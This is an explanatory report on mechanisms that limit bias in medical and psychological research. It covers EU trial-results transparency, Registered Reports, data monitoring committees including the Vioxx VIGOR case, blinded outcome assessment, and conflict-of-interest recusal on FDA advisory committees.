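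A stricter EU law took effect in 2022, with a new register and powers for national regulators to impose penalties. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, examined the first 234 trials due to report results. Sponsors had posted results on time for 116 and late for 20, and had posted nothing of substance for 98. In 47 of the supposed results documents, sponsors had omitted the number of participants, the data for some primary outcomes, or both. The threat of a penalty was evidently not enough to make sponsors comply. One national regulator admitted that it couldn't identify its own overdue trials.

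The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the register, responded within weeks of a complaint from health groups. In its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), EMA reported adding email reminders for sponsors and tools that let each country track its missing results. By November, according to Bruckner's *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (2026), EMA was publishing the share of due results that were missing, which was below 10%.

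The drop from 42% missing to under 10% doesn't show how much checking helped, because the two figures measure different things. Bruckner counted empty or uninformative documents as missing, whereas regulators apparently don't examine what sponsors upload. EMA also knows which sponsors have received extensions, and many more trials were due by the time of the later figure. An independent dashboard, ctis.eu, showed results posted on time for 61.5% of 1,764 trials past their calculated deadline, though, like Bruckner, it couldn't account for every permitted delay. EMA plans to require results as structured numbers, which would make empty documents harder to file, but it has set no date and has not said whether anyone will check the data.

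## Journal acceptance before the results are known

Registering a study commits the investigator to a plan, but journals can still reject the paper because of its results. They prefer clear positive results, so she still has a reason to adjust her analysis until it produces one, or to leave a disappointing study unpublished. A Registered Report is meant to remove that reason by having the journal review her plan and accept the paper in principle before the results exist.

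*The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) traces the modern format to 2012 proposals at two journals, Cortex and Perspectives on Psychological Science. More than 300 journals now offer the format, according to the guide *Practical routes to preregistration*. Most published examples are in psychology and neuroscience.

Researchers' stake here is mostly in publications and careers, so the evidence in this section bears only indirectly on financial conflicts. Few psychologists earn money when a theory turns out to be right, but they need publications to get jobs and grants. At four journals that Chambers and Tzavella examined, PhD students or postdocs were first authors on 77% of the 141 proposals.

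### From plan to publication

Suppose a psychologist thinks that tired people take bigger gambles. Before testing anyone, she sends a journal her hypothesis, methods, and planned sample size and analysis. Many journals require 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it exists and is as large as she expects. She therefore gains nothing by running several small studies and reporting the one that worked. Because her prediction is on file, she also can't present a surprise as something she expected, which is called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known).

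Reviewers then criticise the plan while the researcher can still change it. Some journals, such as Nature Human Behaviour, reject plans whose question seems unimportant, while Cortex asks only whether the question is scientifically valid. Neither journal can favour a study for its findings, because there aren't any yet.

If the plan passes, the journal grants acceptance in principle, a promise to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the researcher follows the plan and interprets the evidence fairly. This step changes her incentives the most, because publication no longer depends on whether she finds an effect. She then usually registers the approved plan in a public repository.

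While she collects the data, she can make only minor changes to the plan, and the editor must approve them. She no longer has a career reason to stop recruiting when the result happens to look significant, or to drop participants whose data don't fit her hypothesis. But she still handles the data herself, and she may want her theory to be true.

The second review checks whether the researcher kept to the plan. The *Registered Reports Guidelines* that one journal gives its reviewers tell them to check whether the introduction and hypotheses are unchanged, whether the data passed quality checks agreed in advance, and whether any extra analyses are sound. Reviewers may not reopen the design, so they can't reject an unwelcome result by finding a flaw in a method they already approved. At the three journals where Chambers edits Registered Reports, the rejection rate at this stage was zero. The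 journals evidently keep their promise to publish whatever the results, but this also means that they rejected no paper at this stage for departing from the plan.

Outsiders can check whether a study followed its plan only if they can see the plan. In 2018, half of 70 journals offering the format required authors to make the plan public. By the time of Chambers and Tzavella's review, 87% of 213 journals did.

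If the cardiologist with shares in a drug company published her trial this way, she would no longer need a positive result to get published, but a positive result would still raise the value of her shares. Fixing the analysis in advance would give her fewer ways to produce one, though she would still have discretion in how she gathered the evidence.

### The gap in positive results

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

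*Positive result rates in psychology*, Scheel's 2019 conference paper on the same project with slightly smaller samples, describes the sampling method. For the standard papers, Scheel searched psychology and psychiatry journals from 2013 to 2018 for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis" and drew at random from the matches. The Registered Reports came from a list kept by the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes the format. Scheel then recorded whether each paper reported support for its first hypothesis, counting partial support as support.

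The 96% figure is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists tested. If a share p of the hypotheses are true, and researchers report everything they test, then

share of positive results = p × power + (1 − p) × 0.05

where 0.05 is the usual chance of a false positive. With 90% power, a rate of 44% fits a world in which a little under half of the hypotheses are true. But no value of p gives 96%. Even if every hypothesis were true, 90% power would produce positive results only 90% of the time, and Scheel describes power in psychology as notoriously low. Counting partial support could raise the rate somewhat without any misconduct. Still, the standard papers almost certainly contained too many positive results, so a lower rate is probably more accurate.

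### Other explanations for the gap

Registered Reports repeat earlier experiments more often than standard papers do, and many psychology findings fail to replicate. In the 2019 sample, 42 of the 68 Registered Reports included a replication, but none of the standard papers did. The results supported the first hypothesis in 36% of the replications and 54% of the other Registered Reports, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). In the 2021 data, leaving out replications raised the rate for Registered Reports to about 50%, so replications explain roughly 6 points of the 52-point gap between Registered Reports and standard papers.

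Larger studies detect real effects more often, so if Registered Reports had more statistical power, they should have had more positive results, not fewer. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, a Cardiff University thesis, found that 43% of Registered Reports included a power analysis, compared with 13% of standard papers. However, the Registered Reports' samples were not significantly larger after exclusions, so power probably had little influence on the gap in positive results.

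Also, only three journals in the 2021 comparison supplied both Registered Reports and standard papers, and journals that offer Registered Reports may be stricter about everything they publish. O'Mahony therefore matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two standard papers from the same journal and, where possible, the same issue. She also coded every hypothesis instead of only the first. Among papers that stated hypotheses, the average share of a paper's hypotheses that were fully or partly supported was 46% in Registered Reports and 78% in standard papers. Counting only full support, the figures were 35% and 62%.

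*Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in sport and exercise science, using papers from the same journals and years. The study, which was a Registered Report, found only ten Registered Reports with a hypothesis.

| Comparison | Registered Reports | Standard papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, first hypothesis | 44% | 96% | 52 points |
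| O'Mahony, all hypotheses, same journals | 46% | 78% | 32 points |
| Tsai and colleagues, first hypothesis, same journals | 70% | 86% | 16 points |
| Tsai and colleagues, all hypotheses, same journals | 54% | 79% | 25 points |

The 16-point gap could be chance (p = 0.095). The 25-point gap was statistically significant, but it rests on 41 hypotheses from the same ten papers, and hypotheses in one paper often succeed or fail together. The baseline is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on how researchers choose the papers and what they count as support. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a survey of 2,006 sports science articles, found that the results supported the hypothesis in only 55.5% of the articles that stated one, a much lower share than in Tsai and colleagues' standard papers.

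### Which authors choose the format

Authors may save the format for hypotheses they doubt, because it protects them if the results are negative. Chambers and Tzavella raise this possibility and suggest comparing how plausible the hypotheses are in each kind of paper. If the guarantee of acceptance encouraged authors to test riskier ideas, the lower rate of positive results would be an effect of the format but not a reduction in bias, since the same studies might have produced the same results in an ordinary journal.

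Careful researchers may also be more likely to choose the format. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review papers from a set of 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers, some by the same authors and some from the same journals. The reviewers scored Registered Reports higher on all 19 criteria, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). The difference was large for rigour, but small enough to be due to chance for novelty and creativity. This is evidence against the concern that the format produces dull research.

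The same study shows signs of self-selection. O'Mahony reports a median sample of 118 in ordinary papers by authors who had also written Registered Reports, compared with 78 in ordinary papers from the same journals. These authors apparently ran larger studies even without the format, and they may also have reported more candidly.

Several of these researchers also have a nonfinancial stake in the format. Chambers helped to launch it and supervised O'Mahony's thesis, and the Center for Open Science employed several of Soderberg's co-authors. O'Mahony's coders knew which papers were Registered Reports, and Soderberg's study could only partly hide this from its reviewers. Reviewers who were neutral or sceptical about the format still preferred the Registered Reports, which makes enthusiasm for the format a less likely explanation for the scores.

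### Preregistration without a promise to publish

Psychologists can also preregister a study without any journal agreeing to publish it, much as investigators register clinical trials. This commits them to a plan but leaves the incentive to find a positive result. Comparing preregistration alone with acceptance before results therefore helps to separate the effect of committing to a plan from the effect of being promised publication.

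Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64% of preregistered psychology papers and 79% of papers that weren't preregistered. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, was 0.16 in the preregistered papers and 0.36 in the others. But the preregistered group included some Registered Reports, so the journals' promise to publish whatever the results may have caused part of the difference.

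In 2023, researchers made a similar comparison using preregistered studies that were not Registered Reports. They paired each of 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for preregistration with a study that cited similar literature and appeared in the same year. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 participants against 116), and more than twice as many included a power analysis. Their effects were slightly smaller on average (0.29 against 0.36), but that difference could be due to chance.

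The comparison may hide a real difference, because the researchers counted results differently in the two groups. They counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis in the preregistered studies, but nearly every test in the results sections of the others, including tests whose outcome the authors may not have cared about. This probably lowered the figure for the other studies, which is well below the 96% that Scheel and colleagues found by looking only at the first hypothesis.

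The difference was much larger for a registry in parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities. *Study preregistration* reports significant results for 16% of 100 preregistered hypotheses, compared with 46.6% of 204 hypotheses in papers without preregistration. Most scientists doubt that psychic effects exist, so the lower figure is presumably nearer the truth. Researchers posted the preregistered results in the registry, so journals could not filter out the failures. That may explain as much of the difference as the fixed plan does.

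Researchers also often stray from their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a search for preregistered studies and Registered Reports that used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Of 385 such studies, 92 had led to published papers, only 15 of which fully followed the registered plan. The count combines both kinds of study, so we can't use it to judge how much the journals' second review helps. Registered Reports also share a weakness with ordinary papers, which is that their hypotheses are often vague. O'Mahony could clearly identify about the same share of hypotheses in each, 69% and 68%, so authors still had some freedom to decide afterwards what counted as support.

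### How much to credit to the format

The 52-point gap overstates the effect of the format. The matched comparisons give gaps of 16 to 32 points, and even these partly reflect differences between authors and the larger share of replications among Registered Reports. In O'Mahony's sample, about 28% of Registered Reports directly repeated other researchers' experiments, compared with 3% of standard papers.

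The choice of hypotheses is unlikely to explain all of the remaining gap. Suppose all the studies in O'Mahony's sample had 90% power and nobody reported selectively. By the formula above, about 86% of the hypotheses in the standard papers would have to be true, compared with 48% in the Registered Reports. If power in the standard papers were below 78%, they could not reach their observed rate of positive results even if every hypothesis were true. This check is rough, since O'Mahony counted partial support and many papers tested several related hypotheses. But it suggests that the format accounts for a substantial part of the matched gap, perhaps 10 to 25 points, with no firm basis for a narrower estimate.

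The evidence is weaker on how the format achieves this. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, points out that the comparison can't distinguish less selective publication and reporting from fewer false positives. The nearly identical rates in the 2023 comparison suggest that the promise to publish matters more than the plan alone, but this is tentative because of how the researchers counted results. *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports* (Nosek, 2022) proposes a randomised trial of the format, which could remove the problem of authors choosing it themselves.

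## Independent committees that watch trial data

A Registered Report settles the analysis and the promise to publish, but the researcher still handles the data as it comes in. A large drug trial can run for years, and somebody has to check along the way whether the drug is harming patients. If the cardiologist with shares in the manufacturer does the checking, she learns how the trial is going while she can still influence it. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outsiders, usually doctors and at least one statistician, does the checking instead and keeps the interim results from her. The committee sees those results for each treatment group and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

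In 1967, advisers to the US National Heart Institute proposed independent committees to watch trial data because they doubted that people running a trial could be objective about its early results. Drug companies widely adopted these committees in the 1990s, according to the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*.

### Why the sponsor should not see interim results

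Suppose the cardiologist learns halfway through that her drug isn't preventing heart attacks but that patients taking it are living longer. She could openly make death the primary outcome, and readers would have no reason to object. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg, 2012) describes a similar case with an innocent motive. A trial of a related drug reports that it saves lives, so the sponsor of a heart failure trial wants to switch its own outcome to survival. If the people making that decision have seen their interim results, nobody can tell whether the outside news or their own data persuaded them. Keeping those results secret helps honest sponsors too, because they can make the same change without raising suspicion.

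The data reaches the committee without passing through the sponsor. In a blinded trial, the doctors record what happens to each patient without knowing who got the drug. An independent statistician, who has no say in how the trial is run, has the list of who got which treatment and prepares a report in two parts. The open part covers topics such as recruitment and dropouts for all patients combined. The sponsor can read it and attend the session where the committee discusses it.

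Committee members compare the treatment groups in the closed part of the meeting, and FDA recommends that only they and the statistician attend it. FDA considers results unblinded even if the groups are labelled only "A" and "B", because people may still be able to work out which group received which treatment.

The committee then usually recommends that the trial continue as planned. If it recommends a change, it gives the sponsor only the data needed to decide. The sponsor makes the final decision, even if the committee recommends stopping the trial. If the committee finds a safety problem, the sponsor must investigate whether the problem has to be reported to the FDA.

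Ellenberg notes that a statistician from outside the trial may know it less well than the one who designed it, and so may explain the data to the committee less well.

### Charter, members and fees

The committee works under a charter, which members should agree to before any interim analysis and preferably before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out when they will meet, who may attend, what they will see and how they will keep the results confidential. The sponsor may write the charter, and the sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually chooses the members.

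The FDA advises that members have no other role in the trial and no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their committee fees. People known for strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable. The company whose drug the members are judging normally pays their fees. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model*, by Major‐Pedersen, McCullen and colleagues, describes a committee whose members received fees and travel costs from four drug companies at once.

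A stricter rule would shrink the pool of experts, because the people who know a field best have often worked with the companies in it. Some critics want a public body to choose committee members. Ellenberg doubts that one organisation could staff committees for every industry trial, and suggests that the FDA could vet a company's nominees as it vets its own advisers.

US law requires a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent. FDA strongly recommends one where patients risk death or serious illness, but its advice is not binding. FDA's 2024 draft guidance would replace its 2006 guidance, but the agency's website still listed it as a draft in July 2026. Under *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, an updated standard for trial protocols, investigators should describe the committee and its independence, or explain why they don't need one.

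### Stopping boundaries

Each time a committee checks a trial's data, there is another chance of a false positive. Suppose a drug is useless and the committee checks five times, after equal numbers of new patients, and stops the trial if the difference is significant at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. It would be about 23%, as in the registration example, if the five results were unrelated, but each check includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to be similar.

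To see why, let X₁ to X₅ be the standardised results from the five batches of new patients, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if the drug does nothing. The test statistic at look k is

Z_k = (X₁ + … + X_k) / √k

and a false positive occurs if any of the five values lies beyond ±1.96. Looks 4 and 5 share four batches, so their correlation is √(4/5), or 0.89. Looks 1 and 5 share only one, and their correlation is 0.45.

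A stopping boundary brings the total false-positive rate back to 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every look. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts extremely strict and relaxes over time. At look k of five, the test statistic Z_k must exceed 2.04 × √(5/k).

| Look | Chance of a false positive so far, testing at 5% each time | p-value needed to stop, Pocock | p-value needed to stop, O'Brien–Fleming |
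|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 12.6% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Overall false positive rate | 14.2% | 5% | 5% |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the final test is nearly as lenient as it would be in a trial with no early looks, so the committee loses little statistical power by checking the data early. The boundary also keeps a sponsor from ending the trial on a day when the drug happens to look good.

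Committees treat stopping boundaries as guidelines. If a drug crosses the boundary for benefit just as an unexpected side effect appears, members may want more data. They usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

### The VIGOR trial

In January 1999 Merck launched VIGOR, a trial meant to show that its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was gentler on the stomach than an older painkiller, naproxen. More than 8,000 arthritis patients took part. The committee monitoring the trial's data had five members, none of them a cardiologist. A Merck employee attended its private sessions and wrote the minutes.

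According to a 2006 report by NPR, the American public radio network, the members saw that 79 of about 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems by 1 November 1999, compared with 41 on naproxen. They voted to continue the trial and meet again a month later, when the risk on Vioxx was still about twice as high. They again let the trial continue, but asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible.

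*Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a blog post that quotes NPR's report at length, describes what happened next. Merck wanted to wait, but the committee's chairman, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted. Merck then proposed counting only the heart problems reported up to a month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt agreed. Three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients came too late to be counted, so the journal article left them out.

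Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chairman. Soon after agreeing to the cutoff, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. By then the committee had held its last formal meeting, but some patients were still taking the drugs. Weinblatt told NPR that he had used his independent medical judgment throughout and that the committee had finished its task before he took the advisory work. Another member, David Bjorkman, first told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck during that period, then found records of paid talks in the summer of 1999.

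The committee's members said they couldn't tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. Curt Furberg, a trial expert at Wake Forest University, replied that there was no evidence that naproxen did this. He and two other experts thought the committee should have stopped the trial.

Merck's lawyer Ted Mayer defended the committee in a reply to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), by Krumholz, Ross and two colleagues. He argued that stomach and joint specialists suited a trial of stomach problems in arthritis patients, and that Merck had presented the missing data to FDA's advisers in February 2001. He also pointed out that Krumholz, Ross and both colleagues had been consultants to lawyers suing Merck.

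We can't tell from this one committee whether the money affected its judgment. Weinblatt pressed Merck for an analysis the company wanted to postpone, which counts against the idea that he simply served its interests. A committee with no Merck stock might also have hesitated, since the trial had no placebo group to show naproxen's effect. But the members gave the benefit of the doubt to a drug with twice the rate of serious heart problems, and their chairman's finances gave outsiders good reason to distrust that decision.

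FDA's current advice would keep the Merck employee out of the closed sessions and probably rule out a chairman with that much stock. It would not clearly prevent the consulting contract, because FDA advises against ongoing relationships and Weinblatt signed after the last meeting. Screening at the start will not identify members who have a stake because they hope for such work later.

### Committees that stopped a trial

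A different committee monitored a trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo for preventing colon polyps. In September 2004 it recommended stopping the trial because significantly more patients on Vioxx were having heart attacks and other cardiovascular problems, and Merck withdrew the drug (Nissen 2006, *ADAPT*). In the final count, 46 patients on Vioxx had blood clots, including those that cause heart attacks and strokes, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck sponsored this trial too, but because the control was a placebo, nobody could argue that the difference came from a comparison drug protecting the heart. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, which combined the trials in order of date, concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

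The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic example of a committee stopping a harmful treatment. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial of one such drug in which nine patients on the drug died, compared with one on placebo. Other doctors did not learn of the result. CAST randomly assigned patients to drugs that suppressed their irregular beats or to a placebo. In April 1989 its committee recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

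The CAST committee had an easier decision than the VIGOR committee because its trial was designed to study deaths and compared treatment with a placebo. CAST is poor evidence that committees resist commercial pressure, since a public institute, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, ran it. An epoetin trial funded by a company, Ortho Biotech, is more relevant. According to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*, an independent committee ended that trial after finding more deaths and tumour growth among breast cancer patients who took epoetin for anaemia.

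Public funders can also put pressure on committees. The heart institute's staff sat in on the closed sessions of the committee monitoring the Women's Health Initiative, a large set of trials in older women, and refused to let the members meet without them. Ellenberg reports that the institute at times pressed the committee on what to recommend. Many of the outside experts depended on federal grants, which gave them a reason to go along. The institute has since changed its policy to allow sessions without its staff.

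A sponsor can also avoid a committee's scrutiny by not appointing one. In two trials of Vioxx in Alzheimer's patients, the combined death rate was about three times as high on the drug as on placebo. When the FDA asked about safety in December 2001, Merck disclosed that one of the two trials had no monitoring committee.

### What researchers have measured

*The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* covered 1,772 randomised trials published in eight leading journals between 2000 and 2005. Investigators reported having a data monitoring committee in 470 of them (27%). In another 7%, they reported an interim analysis but did not mention a committee. The true share with a committee is probably higher, since some papers will have left it out. In 28 trials, the committee or the interim analysis led to recommendations that might have biased the results, mostly changes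 to the number of patients.

There appears to be no reliable figure for how often committee members have other financial ties to the sponsor. ClinicalTrials.gov has only an optional yes-or-no field for whether a trial has a committee, so an auditor can't use it to identify members and check their finances.

No study seems to have compared bias in trials with a committee to bias in similar trials without one. Such a study would be hard to do well. Sponsors mostly set up committees for large trials of serious illness, which differ from other trials in many ways, and few sponsors would agree to have committees assigned at random.

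Trials that stop early because a treatment appears to work tend to overstate its benefit. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that did not. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped ones would show about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together found no significant benefit. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, and a formal stopping rule did not reduce it.

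Some of this overstatement is unavoidable. Suppose a drug works, and a trial has a 90% chance of detecting its effect. The estimated effect must be more than one and a half times the true one to cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at the second of five looks, so chance has almost certainly inflated the result of a trial that stops there. The boundary limits how often useless drugs appear to work, but it doesn't ensure that the estimated effect is accurate.

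Critics of the study also pointed out that trials that stop early will show larger effects than trials that don't, even if every committee does its job perfectly, so the 0.71 exaggerates the error from using boundaries. Ellenberg reports their view that the bias is small and correctable, and that it would be wrong to keep patients on a worse treatment to get a more precise estimate. But stopping early gives a sponsor a quicker and more favorable result, which is a good reason to leave the timing to others.

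### Blinded outcome assessment

Among safeguards with a measured effect on bias, the closest to a monitoring committee is blinded outcome assessment, in which the person who judges how a patient is doing doesn't know which treatment the patient received. Both keep information from people who might misuse it, but blinded assessment is used when investigators record each patient's outcome.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues collected trials in which both a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same outcome. Because both assessed the same patients and treatments, a systematic difference between their judgments mostly reflects whether they knew which treatment each patient received. This design is much stronger than comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones. The team published three reviews, each covering a different kind of outcome.

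| Review | Trials in the analysis | Exaggeration by unblinded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no outcomes (2012) | 21 | Odds ratio exaggerated by 36% |
| Measurement scales (2013) | 16 | Effect size exaggerated by 68% |
| Time until an event (2014) | 7 | Hazard ratio exaggerated by 27% |

The averages are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 14% to 230%. Most of the outcomes were also subjective, such as how well a patient could function. Blinding should matter much less for deaths.

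The 2014 review also included four eye-infection trials that compared a new pill with the established intravenous form of the same drug. In these trials, unblinded assessors tended to favour the older treatment, though the difference could have been chance. Assessors apparently saw what they expected to see, whichever treatment that favoured. The reviews show how much blinding reduces bias from expectations, but they did not separate assessors with a financial stake from those without one, so we can only guess how much blinding would reduce bias from money.

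## Recusal on drug and vaccine advisory committees

Once a trial is over, the people who judge the drug have to see its results, so an institution can no longer hide the data from those with a stake. It can instead keep them out of the judgment. The FDA does this on its advisory committees, groups of outside experts who discuss a drug or device in public and usually vote on questions from the agency. The FDA considers the vote but makes its own decision. Suppose the cardiologist with shares in a drug company sits on one of these committees when the company's new drug comes up for review.

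### How the FDA screens its advisers

Most committee members are "special government employees", appointed to serve for up to 130 days a year, so the criminal conflict-of-interest statute for federal officials applies to them. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the statute generally forbids members to take part in meetings that could affect their own finances or those of their spouse or children. Before each meeting, members must list on a confidential form any investments, consulting work, grants and similar ties that bear on the topic. The FDA relies on their answers. Its officials told GAO that they don't check other records because they consider those records unreliable or not directly relevant.

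If FDA staff find that a committee member has a conflict, they can recuse her or seek a waiver. The FDA may grant a waiver if her financial interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect her work, or if the committee's need for her expertise outweighs the conflict. In January 2025 it let a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms vote on an injection for leg pain. The FDA must publish a waiver, with its reasons, at least 15 days before the meeting.

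Recusal keeps an adviser with a financial conflict out of one meeting. A milder rule lets her attend but not vote. The FDA once drafted such a rule for anyone with a financial conflict but dropped it from the final policy, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote*. The strictest option is to keep her off the committee entirely, which also deprives it of her views on drugs in which she has no stake.

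According to GAO, the FDA's drug committees, apart from the two that review opioids, invited members 2,566 times between June 2018 and September 2024. Recusals kept members away 123 times (4.8%), and the FDA granted 51 waivers (2%). The cancer committee accounted for 57 of the recusals and 24 of the waivers.

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 capped waivers as a share of the seats at meetings and lowered the cap each year, from 95% in fiscal 2008 to 75% in fiscal 2012. These percentages are presumably relative to the 2007 rate, because a limit of 95% of all seats would have had little effect. If, hypothetically, 20% of seats had needed waivers in 2007, the limit would have been 19% in 2008 and 15% in 2012. Congress removed the cap in 2012, but waivers stayed rare, at under 4% of participants in every year from 2015 to 2024, so something else must be keeping them low now.

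Outsiders can't easily check whether the FDA applies its conflict-of-interest rules consistently. In 2019 it withdrew its published ten-step procedure for deciding these cases, and by March 2026 it hadn't issued a replacement.

### Subtracting the conflicted votes

A simple way to look for the influence of conflicted members is to remove their votes and see whether the result changes. Suppose a committee votes 9 to 6 for a drug, and all four members with ties to industry vote in favor. Without those four, the vote is 6 to 5 against.

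But under a stricter rule, the FDA might have filled the four seats with unconflicted experts. If each were as likely to vote yes as the other eleven members (5 in 11, or 45%), the four would cast 1.8 yes votes on average, and the committee would reject the drug by about 8 to 7. The drug would still win if at least three of them voted yes, which has a one in four chance of happening. The same assumption gives a rough test for bias, since all four would vote yes only about 4% of the time.

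Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, used both methods on the FDA's drug committees. The study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. In transcripts of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004, members and voting consultants declared a conflict in 28% of their appearances. The recusal rate was about 1%.

The voting analysis covered 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a specific product. Excluding the votes of everyone with a tie to the manufacturer or a competitor would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4. It would not have changed the outcome of any meeting.

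The 31 to 8 split is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because some of it is arithmetic. Up to half of the votes were unanimously for the drug. If a committee votes 12 to 0 and three conflicted members leave, the margin shrinks from 12 to 9, even though those three voted the same way as everyone else.

Lurie and colleagues also compared conflicted and unconflicted members at the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes. Members with any tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 17%. The effect was clearest for members with ties to a competitor, who were 20% more likely to vote for it. Ties to the manufacturer showed no significant effect, but only 11 meetings included members with such ties. The FDA may have already screened out the members with the strongest ties to the manufacturer, or people who work with any drug company may tend to be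 friendlier to the industry as a whole.

Conflicted votes have occasionally decided an outcome. In 2005, outside the study period, a committee reviewed the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, the painkiller class that includes Vioxx. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* describes a cancer panel that voted six times on whether to keep certain uses of three immunotherapies. Members with waivers voted to keep them more than three-quarters of the time and other members two-thirds of the time. One of the six results would have changed without the waivers. Reporters picked these meetings because the votes were striking, so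 these cases don't show how often conflicted votes change a result.

### Ties to one company or to several

In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had no ties with members tied only to the drug's sponsor and, separately, with members also tied to its competitors.

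Her results are odds ratios. If 60% of members without ties vote for a drug, their odds of voting for it are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises that to about 2.24, a 69% chance of voting yes. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each group.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote favouring the sponsor | Chance of a yes vote if it is 60% without ties |
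|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 69% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 64% |
| Advisory board seat, for the sponsor only | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 88% |

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) found that members who owned part of the sponsor, or gave paid talks for it alone, were more likely to vote in its favour. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

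An adviser who works for several rival companies may have no reason to favour any of them. But companies also choose their own advisers, and probably prefer experts who already think well of their drugs. Recusing such an expert would remove someone whose favourable opinion didn't come from the money. Pham-Kanter's data can't distinguish these explanations, and since she tested many kinds of tie, the largest figure may be partly due to chance. Her study period also includes all of Lurie's, so the two studies aren't independent.

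If she is right, a rule that bars everyone with a financial tie removes many harmless advisers along with the biased ones. "Not all ties are alike," she told Relias Media. Another expert in the same article wanted members to step aside whenever they had financial ties to the companies involved. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand later reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed results on whether members' conflicts affect their votes.

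### What the subtraction misses

Committee members talk before they vote, so a persuasive cardiologist can change other members' votes. Suppose the committee had voted 11 to 4 for the drug, again with all four conflicted members in favour. Removing them leaves a vote of 7 to 4 for the drug, so by this test they made no difference. But if they had persuaded three colleagues to vote yes during the discussion, the other eleven members would have voted 7 to 4 against the drug without them.

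Lurie and colleagues looked for this kind of influence by checking whether committees with more conflicted members voted more favourably overall, and found no relationship. This is some evidence against a large effect, but a moderate one could easily go undetected in 76 votes on very different drugs.

Both studies also include only the members whom the FDA allowed to vote. Nobody knows how the recused members would have voted, so the results can suggest what a stricter rule might change but not how much bias the existing rule prevents.

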